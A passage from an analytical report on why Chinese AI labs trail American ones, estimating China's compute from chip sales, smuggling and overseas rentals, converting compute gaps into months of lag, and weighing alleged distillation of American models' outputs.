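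Tencent's decisions about how to use its chips may also delay its models. In its results announcement, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三個月及九個月業績公布* (2026), Tencent reported that it had allocated more compute to selling access to models and renting out GPUs. According to 卫夕指北, revenue from GPU rental rose by more than 30% in one quarter. Some of those chips may be unsuitable for training or tied to customers' contracts. But if Hunyuan's next version is late while Tencent rents out more chips that could have trained it, part of the delay will be the company's own choice.

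### Was money the problem?

Shares in AI companies were also falling that autumn, which can make it harder for labs to raise money. A start-up that postponed a large training run in November might have done so because it had lost compute, because it feared a weak funding round, or because investors had become nervous about the loss of compute.

Tencent's accounts make a shortage of money an unlikely explanation for its own delay. The company went from net cash of 58.2 billion yuan at the end of June to net debt of 13.7 billion yuan at the end of September, mainly because it prepaid for compute. Its free cash flow for the quarter was −69.1 billion yuan, or +16.9 billion without the prepayments, which therefore came to 86 billion yuan (about $12 billion). It was still able to sell bonds worth $1.8 billion and 26 billion yuan in October. Mitchell also said that Tencent was withdrawing from some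 of its prepaid contracts because of the recent changes, and that money might come back in some later quarters.

No comparable accounts exist for Moonshot. Zhipu is a public company, but its quarterly results will not show why a particular training run was late.

Chip rental prices can help distinguish the effect of a restriction from a general fall in demand for AI. If investors lose confidence, labs everywhere rent fewer chips, and prices should fall both inside and outside China. If the rule shuts out Chinese customers, prices should fall abroad but rise in China. Early signs fit the second pattern better. The Business Times reported that the hourly cost of renting an Nvidia B300 had fallen 7% since the end of October, from $7.72 to $7.19, and that Asian data centres were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand. According to EconoTimes, the prices of restricted chips inside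 China have risen. But that rise is not specific to November, and a 7% fall over a few weeks could have many causes.

### Labs kept releasing models

The new restrictions did not stop releases in the short term. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, after American companies began tightening their safeguards. On 23 November, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which Zhipu says can match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters because of a new design.

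These releases show that labs can improve an existing model without the compute needed to train a much larger one, but not that the restrictions are harmless. Moonshot had finished K3.1 Pro before the rule existed, and Constantin describes GLM-5.4 as a stopgap. A lab might release several such upgrades on schedule while its next generation falls further behind. Counting every release would miss this delay, so it is more useful to measure how long a lab takes to reach a given level of capability.

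If Zhipu's description of GLM-5.4 is right, the delay of GLM-5.5 also matters less than its length suggests, because users would already have a model that performs about as well as one of GLM-5.5's size was expected to. If the description is wrong, independent tests should show larger models clearly outperforming GLM-5.4.

### Which lab depends on what

The labs differ enough for their releases in 2027 to be informative. The table sets out what was publicly known by early December 2026.

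| Lab | Overseas compute | American models' outputs | Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Rents it to train its models | Safeguards have slowed it | Plans to approach chipmakers |
| Zhipu | Apparently enough for the rule to threaten GLM-5.5 | Safeguards partly blamed for GLM-5.5's delay | Has its own data centre, partly running |
| Tencent | Enough for the rule to affect training | No delay attributed to safeguards | Runs finished models on them |
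| Alibaba | Reportedly used Nvidia chips in Malaysia | No delay attributed to safeguards | Plans to train its next model on them |
| DeepSeek | Little public information | No delay attributed to safeguards | Uses them for some training and running |

Moonshot is the most exposed to the remote-access rule. According to Cornelißen, The Information found that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial for developing Kimi K3. Zhipu's exposure is less certain because its new data centre uses Chinese chips, which the rule does not cover. But the rule would not threaten GLM-5.5 if Zhipu could train it there, so the company presumably still needs some Nvidia chips elsewhere.

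The entry for Alibaba's overseas compute comes from a New York Times report, which The Business Times summarised, that another company had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor, Malaysia. The lack of a reported delay at Tencent or Alibaba does not rule out their use of American models' outputs.

### What delays in 2027 would point to each lever

Moonshot's delays alone can't show the cause, because the company depends on both overseas compute and American models. Comparing Tencent with Zhipu is more useful. If Tencent's next model is late and Zhipu catches up, the loss of overseas compute is the better explanation. If Zhipu stays behind and Tencent does not, safeguards against distillation become a more likely cause.

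Release dates would also help separate the two effects. Any effect of the remote-access rule should grow after 17 February, when the grace period for existing services ends. It should be largest for new models that need long training runs, and small for upgrades such as GLM-5.4. Any effect of the safeguards should have started by October 2026. It should ease for Moonshot if Google's and Meta's models turn out to be good substitutes, and return if those companies also learn to block it.

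Trouble with Chinese chips would produce a different pattern, in which Alibaba would be late despite having planned for the loss of Nvidia's chips, and DeepSeek might be late again. Counterpoint Research analyst Wei Sun told Bloomberg that DeepSeek could be better placed than other specialist labs, because it has designed its software and hardware to work efficiently together and has experience with Huawei's chips. If DeepSeek and Alibaba both release strong models on time, Chinese chips will have become a better substitute for Nvidia's in training than they were in 2025. That would reduce the effect of the American chip controls from then on, but would not show that they had been ineffective before.

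A shortage of money should affect Moonshot and Zhipu more than Tencent and Alibaba, which can borrow or use profits from other businesses. The safeguards should produce nearly the same pattern. Analysts could check whether the start-ups had also cut hiring or left affordable compute unused, which would suggest a lack of money. If a lab kept spending but scored poorly on skills it had previously copied from American models, that would be better evidence that the safeguards were responsible.

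Competition among the labs for the same supplies will distort some comparisons. If Moonshot loses its foreign rentals and buys Chinese chips instead, fewer will be left for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's next model might then be late as well, and comparing the two would understate the effect of the rule. The H200s that reached large internet companies between August and November could also distort the comparison, by speeding up Tencent's next model while the rule slows it.

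Expected release dates also depend on what counts as a release. Tencent has said it releases a major version of Hunyuan about every two months, but it counts previews and finished versions separately. It previewed Hy3 in late April 2026 and Hy4 four months later, on 28 August. At that pace, a preview of the next generation would be due at the end of December. Nobody can call it late before then, and a delay of a few weeks would mean little because the estimate is based on only two previews.

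## How much of the gap does computing power explain?

The delays of autumn 2026 suggest that losing rented chips can hold up a model by months. They don't show how much of the existing lag comes from a shortage of compute. The effect of compute is easier to study than that of data or talent, because analysts can count chips and roughly convert a difference in compute into a difference in time. But the count could be wrong by a factor of two, and the conversion depends on disputed growth rates.

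### How analysts count China's chips

Analysts usually measure compute in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same processing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the broadest estimate, combining customs records with data on domestic production. It finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

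ChinaTalk's two-part *How Much Compute Does China Have?* first adds up the supply of computing power from each source, mostly up to the end of 2025.

| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
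| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Without the chips rented abroad, it is 1.8 million, or 9%, close to the share in Epoch AI's customs data.

Smuggling is much harder to estimate than legal sales, which appear in the sellers' accounts. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the compute in the country. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range most of China's compute would be smuggled.

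Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing from legitimate supply chains, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nine-tenths of the total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, appears to have far fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. Epoch AI then lowered the figure to allow for false allegations and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators detect about 25% of smuggled chips, but that the rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. If investigators had detected 100,000 smuggled chips, for example, the true total would be 400,000 at a 25% detection rate, 1 million at 10% and 125,000 at 80%.

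The other approach multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Its median was 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the missing chips. The two results are close, but their ranges are so wide that they could easily have agreed by chance. A single case can also change the total. ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro allegations became public.

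Trade records provide a way to estimate smuggling without relying on criminal cases. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so importers there have less reason to hide them than exporters in Malaysia do. If the missing $3.2 billion of servers had the same ratio of price to computing power as those in the Supermicro case, they would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these may be the same chips that appear in the criminal cases. Part of the mismatch could also have a legal explanation, because importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next. A legal server sent from Malaysia through Hong Kong could therefore appear in China's figures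 for imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for exports to China.

### Huawei's output and the Horinger data centre

Huawei is China's largest chip supplier, but its output is small by world standards. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, and Nvidia to sell 5.9 million much more powerful ones. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's 880,000 is less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's output is only 6% of Nvidia's. The United States has other suppliers too. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that shipments of Google's own AI chips came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice Huawei's expected output for the year.

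Epoch AI based the Huawei estimate on the supply of memory, which limits production more than anything else. Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips would use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 510,000 would use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and the remaining 750,000 would use slower memory. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

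Other analysts think China makes even fewer chips. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that the H200 rule of January 2026 could allow exports of up to 1 million chips to China, with about four times the total computing power of the chips China could make that year. That implies Chinese production of about 250,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of Epoch AI's figure for Huawei alone.

Satellite images help analysts check individual sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses them to track finished buildings and spinning cooling-tower fans at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. It estimates the site's power from its cooling equipment, and its chips from its power, company statements and the chip models available at the time. By this method, Horinger grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026 to 81,000 in August, which is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre,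 SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that a larger site in the same region, which ByteDance may use, has 123,000.

Satellites can miss sites that nobody has identified, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat counts of known Chinese clusters as lower bounds. Official figures are broader. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported that Inner Mongolia had 297,000 petaflops of AI compute in May 2026, about a seventh of the national total, which would put that total at about 2.1 million petaflops. An H100 supplies about one petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic and two in 8-bit, so China's total would equal about 2.1 million H100s if officials counted 16-bit operations, or about 1 million if they counted 8-bit. ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million inside the country falls within that range.

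The second part of ChinaTalk's study worked from demand, estimating that China would need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents to serve all its AI users and train its models. It assumed that only 20% of the chips China has bought are working at any moment, which gives a total of 2.8 million, the same as in the first part. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends on the 20% assumption. The total falls to 1.9 million if 30% of the chips are working and rises to 5.6 million if 10% are.

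H100-equivalents also measure theoretical processing power, which can make Chinese chips look better for training than they are. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has about five times the processing power of Huawei's Ascend 950DT but does eight to ten times as much useful work in training, while its advantage in running finished models is only about threefold. The roughly 1.5 million H20s that China bought count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 at serving users.

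### Why the national total can mislead

A count of the chips in China misses those that Chinese developers rent abroad. Customs records assign a chip in a Malaysian data centre to Malaysia, whoever uses it. Epoch AI's database doesn't solve the problem, because it tracks who owns chips and most leading developers rent theirs.

These missing chips may be the ones that matter most for China's best models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, accessed remotely. Chinese engineers have also gone there in person, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025). They flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models there and take them home.

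Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute China rents. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure comes from reported deals, and the upper one includes every chip that cloud companies could rent to anyone. King thinks the truth is probably near the lower figure. ChinaTalk's median estimate is about 1 million, but it doubts that Chinese labs can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. Carnegie's account suggests that the distance should matter little, because chips in training mostly exchange data with others in the same data centre.

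A large national total also doesn't mean any one lab has many chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, OpenAI alone had 2 to 3 million, about as many as ChinaTalk finds for all of China.

China's compute is divided among dozens of AI developers, and much of it runs other services, such as video recommendations and surveillance. According to the leaked minutes, DeepSeek had about 20,000 Nvidia chips and 16,000 Huawei chips in July 2026. If each Huawei chip counts as half an H100, DeepSeek had 28,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of ChinaTalk's national total. That is closer to one-hundredth of OpenAI's compute than to the one-twentieth Liang mentioned. He may have meant compute for research, though, since OpenAI needs many of its chips to serve users.

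Chinese developers can't easily close this gap by pooling their chips, because chips from different Chinese makers use different software and connections, as Cunningham notes, and are hard to combine for one training run. New data centres won't necessarily add to training either. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia but has no current plans to train on them, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by TechNode (2026).

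### Turning a compute gap into a lag

*Effective compute* is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms and data it is used with. Suppose two developers use equally good methods, but one always has a tenth of the other's compute. Both add compute and improve their methods at the same rate. The smaller developer will reach each level of capability later, once its effective compute has grown tenfold. The lag in months is

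12 × ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute).

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, close to the 4.6-fold growth that CSIS cited, and efficiency grows threefold, then effective compute grows 4.5 × 3 = 13.5-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold compute gap causes a lag of 10.6 months.

The formula can also convert a lag into a compute gap. Epoch AI put the average lag for 2023 to 2025 at seven months, which corresponds to a 4.6-fold gap in compute (13.5^(7/12)). If the real gap is tenfold, Chinese developers have made up a factor of 2.2 (10 ÷ 4.6) in some other way, such as by training on American models' outputs.

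More recent growth rates barely change this result. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for the leading language models grows fivefold a year, which would shorten the lag caused by a tenfold gap to 10.2 months. Epoch AI's 90% range for this growth, fourfold to sixfold, changes the lag by less than a month either way.

Estimates of efficiency growth vary much more. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, found that algorithms improve about threefold a year, but it measured the cost of running models rather than training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares that result with two others, and all three fall between 2.8-fold and fourfold a year. Epoch AI considers tenfold or more possible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked the least training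 compute used to reach each capability level and found that it fell 60-fold a year.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Lag from a tenfold gap | Compute gap equal to a seven-month lag | Factor made up in other ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 3-fold | 10.6 months | 4.6-fold | 2.2 |
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 10.2 months | 4.9-fold | 2.1 |
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 13.7 months | 3.2-fold | 3.1 |
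| 5-fold | 10-fold | 7.1 months | 9.8-fold | 1.0 |
| 5-fold | 60-fold | 4.8 months | 28-fold | 0.4 |

The third row uses the growth in total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. Training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever, so their growth may eventually slow to that rate. In the fourth row, the compute gap alone predicts the observed lag. In the last row, Chinese developers are further behind than their compute predicts, so something else must be slowing them. But MIRI's rate probably already includes savings from training on other models' outputs, so it is a poor choice for estimating the effect of compute alone.

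The estimated lag depends as much on the size of the compute gap as on the growth rates. If compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold each year, a fivefold compute gap gives a lag of 7.1 months and a twentyfold gap gives 13.3 months. Liang estimated that DeepSeek had one-twentieth of the American companies' compute and was 12 to 18 months behind, which fits the twentyfold result well.

The US has 72% of world compute and China has 10%, a 7.2-fold gap that implies a lag of 8.7 months. Using ChinaTalk's 14% for China, which includes rented chips, reduces the implied lag to 7.3 months. That is very close to the observed average, but the estimate deserves little confidence because it assumes that the leading lab in each country gets the same share of its country's chips.

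The formula also assumes that the smaller developer's compute keeps growing. If a restriction stopped that growth completely, the developer could rely only on better methods. If those methods improved efficiency threefold a year, the developer would take 25 months to make up a tenfold gap.

### Can a lab with a tenth of the compute keep up?

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) argued that labs with far less compute probably can't keep up with the leaders. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The smaller labs could try to use their compute more efficiently by inventing better methods, copying other labs' methods or training on stronger models' outputs. But an efficiency gain narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller lab more. If a new method halves the compute that both labs need, the ratio between their compute stays the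 same.

Epoch AI doubts that smaller labs will invent better methods faster. A shortage of chips encourages them to economise, and DeepSeek has produced several influential techniques. But labs need compute to test ideas, and some methods save more compute at larger scales. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed modern language models and reasoning models. In a separate article for Epoch AI, a University of Chicago team reported that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. This history suggests that compute matters, but companies with the most compute also tend to have the most researchers, so it doesn't show which produced the advances.

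Copying a method takes fewer resources than inventing one. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Their version scored 80% on a measure where the original scored 90%. But a lab that copies a method still has to train a new model, and its rival moves ahead in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which would make little sense if they could simply copy what works. Copying also helps American labs, which can read the methods that DeepSeek publishes.

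Epoch AI considers training on stronger models' outputs the most promising of the three. It guesses, with low confidence, that this narrows the compute gap by a factor of several, but less than ten.

This argument fits the conversion above, in which Chinese labs had made up a factor of only about two. The case against a tenfold saving is weaker, because separate gains multiply. If distillation cut the computing power needed by a factor of 3, copied methods by a factor of 2 and more careful engineering by a factor of 1.7, together they would cover a tenfold gap. Epoch AI responds that American labs benefit from most of these gains too.

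The factor of two is net of any disadvantages. In 2024, Liang thought Chinese labs needed four times as much compute for the same result because their methods and data were weaker. If that were still true, they would have had to make up a factor of about eight elsewhere to be only seven months behind.

Epoch AI also notes that neither the compute gap nor the capability gap seems to have changed much over time. This is weak evidence that the compute gap causes the capability gap, since both could also have stayed steady if something else kept Chinese labs behind. The compute gap also may not have been steady. The gap in training compute has grown somewhat, and Epoch AI has too little data on labs' total compute to measure that gap properly.

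### What DeepSeek's V3 and R1 show

DeepSeek's reported costs are the best-known evidence that a lab can do without much compute. The company reported spending $5.6 million on V3's final training run and only $294,000 more on the further training that turned V3 into R1.

The 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 are plausible. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations in total, nearly all of them for V3. That works out to about 400 trillion operations per second for each chip, a fifth of the H800's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The final run therefore did not require a hidden stock of chips. ChinaTalk still adds 50% to the hours because it suspects that Chinese labs understate how much compute they use.

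The stated cost also excludes staff, failed runs and the experiments DeepSeek used to decide what to train. Cunningham estimates that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model. If the share was one-fifth, developing V3 would have taken about 14 million chip-hours, or $28 million at the same rental price. DeepSeek also inherited expertise and equipment from its parent company, High-Flyer. By mid-2022, High-Flyer had spent more than 1.2 billion yuan (about $180 million) on two data centres, according to a Financial Times report cited by CSIS.

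Even so, R1 appears to have been remarkably efficient. Epoch AI speculates that OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, took 4 × 10²⁵ operations, ten times as many as R1. R1 came out only four months after OpenAI first released a version of o1. If efficiency triples every year, four months of normal progress reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.4. That leaves a factor of about 7, much more than the factor of 2 calculated from the average lag.

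Kimi K3 gives a similar result. Cunningham estimates that its main training run took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, a twentieth of Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released a year earlier. Yet K3 scores higher on the ECI. A year of normal progress would explain a factor of 3, again leaving a factor of about 7 unexplained. But Moonshot hasn't said how much data it trained K3 on, so Cunningham assumed the same amount as for another Chinese model. Epoch AI also suspects that Grok 4's training used compute inefficiently, which would make K3 look more efficient by comparison.

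Much of this efficiency comes from a design called *mixture of experts*, which uses only part of a model for each token, or word fragment. LongCat 2.0, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion per token. Training compute is usually estimated as six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. LongCat was trained on 35 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations. Using every parameter for each token would have taken about 33 times as many.

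These savings show that training compute can be a poor guide to how good a single model is. More compute could still be useful to DeepSeek or Moonshot, since a more efficient lab can also get more out of each extra chip. The savings may not give Chinese labs a lasting advantage, because DeepSeek published its main methods and labs with many more chips could use them too. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 model was still about eight months behind.

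### Why chip controls may explain less than compute does

Suppose Chinese labs have a tenth of American labs' compute, and this alone puts them 10.2 months behind. The chip controls would have caused that whole lag only if both sides would otherwise have had equal compute. If Chinese labs would have had a quarter as much anyway, because they spend less, they would still have been 6.1 months behind. The controls would then account for the other 4.1 months, or 40% of the lag due to compute.

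Chinese companies probably would have bought fewer chips than American ones even in a free market. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. It also estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than DeepSeek raised in its funding round. But a shortage of chips may itself have lowered the Chinese companies' revenue. At least one Chinese company can also spend on the American scale, since Tencent prepaid about $12 billion for compute in the same quarter.

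Weak domestic chipmaking could also have caused a gap without the chip controls. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls, and that fewer than half of the chips SMIC makes with its 7-nanometre process work, compared with 90% at TSMC. China had this weakness before 2022, but American controls on chipmaking tools have made it harder to fix.

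Imported and Chinese-made chips are substitutes, so restricting chipmaking tools would hardly slow China's AI labs if they could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted. In the short run, allowing chip imports would make much more difference than allowing tool imports, because new factories take years to build. CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, estimated that 3 million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

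Exporters asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, which gives a rough idea of how many more chips Chinese companies might buy. If all arrived and each were as powerful as an H100, China's compute would rise from 2.8 million H100-equivalents, ChinaTalk's figure, to 6.2 million. That 2.2-fold increase would shorten the lag by about three and a half months if American compute stayed the same.

The gain from lifting the chip controls could be smaller. Exporters may have applied for more chips than they had buyers for, and Beijing might not have let them all in. Legal purchases would also partly replace smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, which together provide about 1.5 million of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents, because Chinese companies would have less reason to use those sources. Much of the benefit would then be a lower price, since smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times what the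 manufacturer charges. The gain could also be larger, because the calculation leaves out chips that Chinese companies would have bought in earlier years and the revenue those chips would have earned.

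## How much do Chinese labs depend on American models' outputs and other data?

Chinese labs trail American ones by less than their compute would predict. According to a Reuters story in AsiaOne, a US official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

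American restrictions barely affect ordinary training data, which is the text, code and practice tasks that people write or collect. The outputs of stronger models can replace some of this data, but American companies try to stop Chinese labs from training on their models' outputs.

Each stage of training needs different data. According to ARI, pre-training takes trillions of tokens of raw text, and fine-tuning takes millions of carefully chosen examples. *Reinforcement learning*, in which the model learns from graded attempts at tasks, takes millions of tasks with solutions, or simulated environments. American models' answers are most useful for fine-tuning, though a strong model can also write tasks and grade attempts for reinforcement learning.

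### Why distillation saves compute

Distillation has a technical meaning and an everyday one, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* explains. In the technical sense, a "student" model learns to match the probability that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives one word 90% and another 6%, the student learns both numbers. In the everyday sense, which is the one at issue in the dispute over Chinese labs, the student learns only from the text the teacher produced. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that outsiders can't do the technical kind with the leading American models because the companies don't reveal the necessary information.

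Suppose a lab's model solves a certain type of hard problem in 5% of attempts. The lab needs an average of 20 attempts to get one correct solution to train on. A stronger model that succeeds 80% of the time needs an average of 1.25 attempts, and it runs on another company's chips. If fine-tuning on the stronger model's solutions raises the weaker model's success rate to 25%, the weaker model then produces a correct solution every 4 attempts on average during reinforcement learning, instead of every 20. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) describes the same effect, in which a fine-tuned model can solve more of the problems in reinforcement learning and so learns from harder examples.

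American models' outputs are therefore a partial substitute for compute. Lambert thinks Chinese labs have probably become very good at using them, because a lab with more money than it can spend on chips has few other ways to make up for the shortage. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading American AI companies, notes that the student model's abilities depend on both how many outputs the lab obtains and how much compute it has for training. A lab short of chips can gain a lot from a modest number of outputs, but it doesn't have enough compute to make full use of an unlimited supply.

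### Experiments on the savings

In the clearest experiment, the teacher and student models were all Chinese. DeepSeek fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, prepared with its own R1 model. Epoch AI lists the results on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students; MATH, a set of competition problems; and GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions.

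| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model scored within 3 points of R1 on MATH but 9 points below it on GPQA. The smallest scored 13 points below R1 on MATH and 51 below it on AIME, so a small model can learn routine skills from a teacher more easily than difficult ones.

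Transferring these skills took little compute. One pass over 4 billion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations (6 × 32 billion × 4 billion), about 1/5,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for training R1. That figure excludes the compute Alibaba had already used to pre-train the students and the compute needed to build the teacher.

Epoch AI found that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score severalfold on GPQA and at least a hundredfold on MATH. The saving varies so much between the two tests that it is weak evidence of a model's general ability.

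Olmo 3, a fully open American model that Lambert helped build, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on about a sixth as many tokens, and so with about a sixth of the training compute. Its developers also used methods other than distillation, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. That figure excludes the millions of GPU-hours that Lambert estimates were used to generate the synthetic training data. When a Chinese lab trains on an American model's answers, the American company supplies the compute that generates them.

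The Epoch AI analysis also considers OpenAI's "mini" models, which plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do noticeably worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge. The analysis's guess of a several-fold saving is based on this mixed evidence.

If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, as in the conversion used earlier, a threefold saving equals 4.9 months of progress and a sixfold saving equals 7.9. A lab that suddenly lost a threefold saving without replacing it would eventually fall about five months further behind. That estimate is probably too high for a leading Chinese lab, which could instead use its own best model or a rival's open model as a teacher.

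These experiments show that a student model can cheaply acquire skills its teacher already has, mostly on questions with short answers that are easy to check. The students were all smaller than today's leading models. Moonshot needs a model that can work through long tasks about as well as its teacher can. No lab seems to have published a comparison of two such models, one trained with American outputs and one without.

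### What the American companies alleged

Chinese researchers have described some distillation in their own work. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and built 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material for smaller Qwen models. These papers are good evidence that distillation was common, since the researchers had no reason to invent it. They don't show how much it contributed to Alibaba's strongest models.

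The allegations of 2026 concerned much larger quantities. In February, Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in breach of its terms. It also accused Alibaba in June, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by SCSP, another Washington think tank. Lambert assumed that an exchange contains 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives a rough idea of the amount of text.

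| Company | Exchanges alleged | Approximate tokens | Main skills targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | Agentic work, coding, vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | Agentic coding, use of tools |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

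OpenAI made similar accusations. According to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, OpenAI reported in the same month as Anthropic's first allegations that Chinese actors had systematically targeted ChatGPT. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that at the end of September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

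The US government made a stronger claim than the companies did. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six Chinese developers and called distillation the "critical core" of their work. The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But they put the scale at billions of tokens, while a single Chinese model, LongCat 2.0, was trained on 35 trillion. Even Lambert's upper estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax together, 400 billion tokens, is about 1% of that.

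The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 to train a later version of V3, but not R1.

China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published by the Chinese state-owned Global Times, that a ministry spokesperson said developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. The spokesperson also threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. American developers also benefit from Chinese work. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent ones were building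 products on Chinese open models, which those models' developers allow.

### Did Kimi K3 learn from Claude Fable 5?

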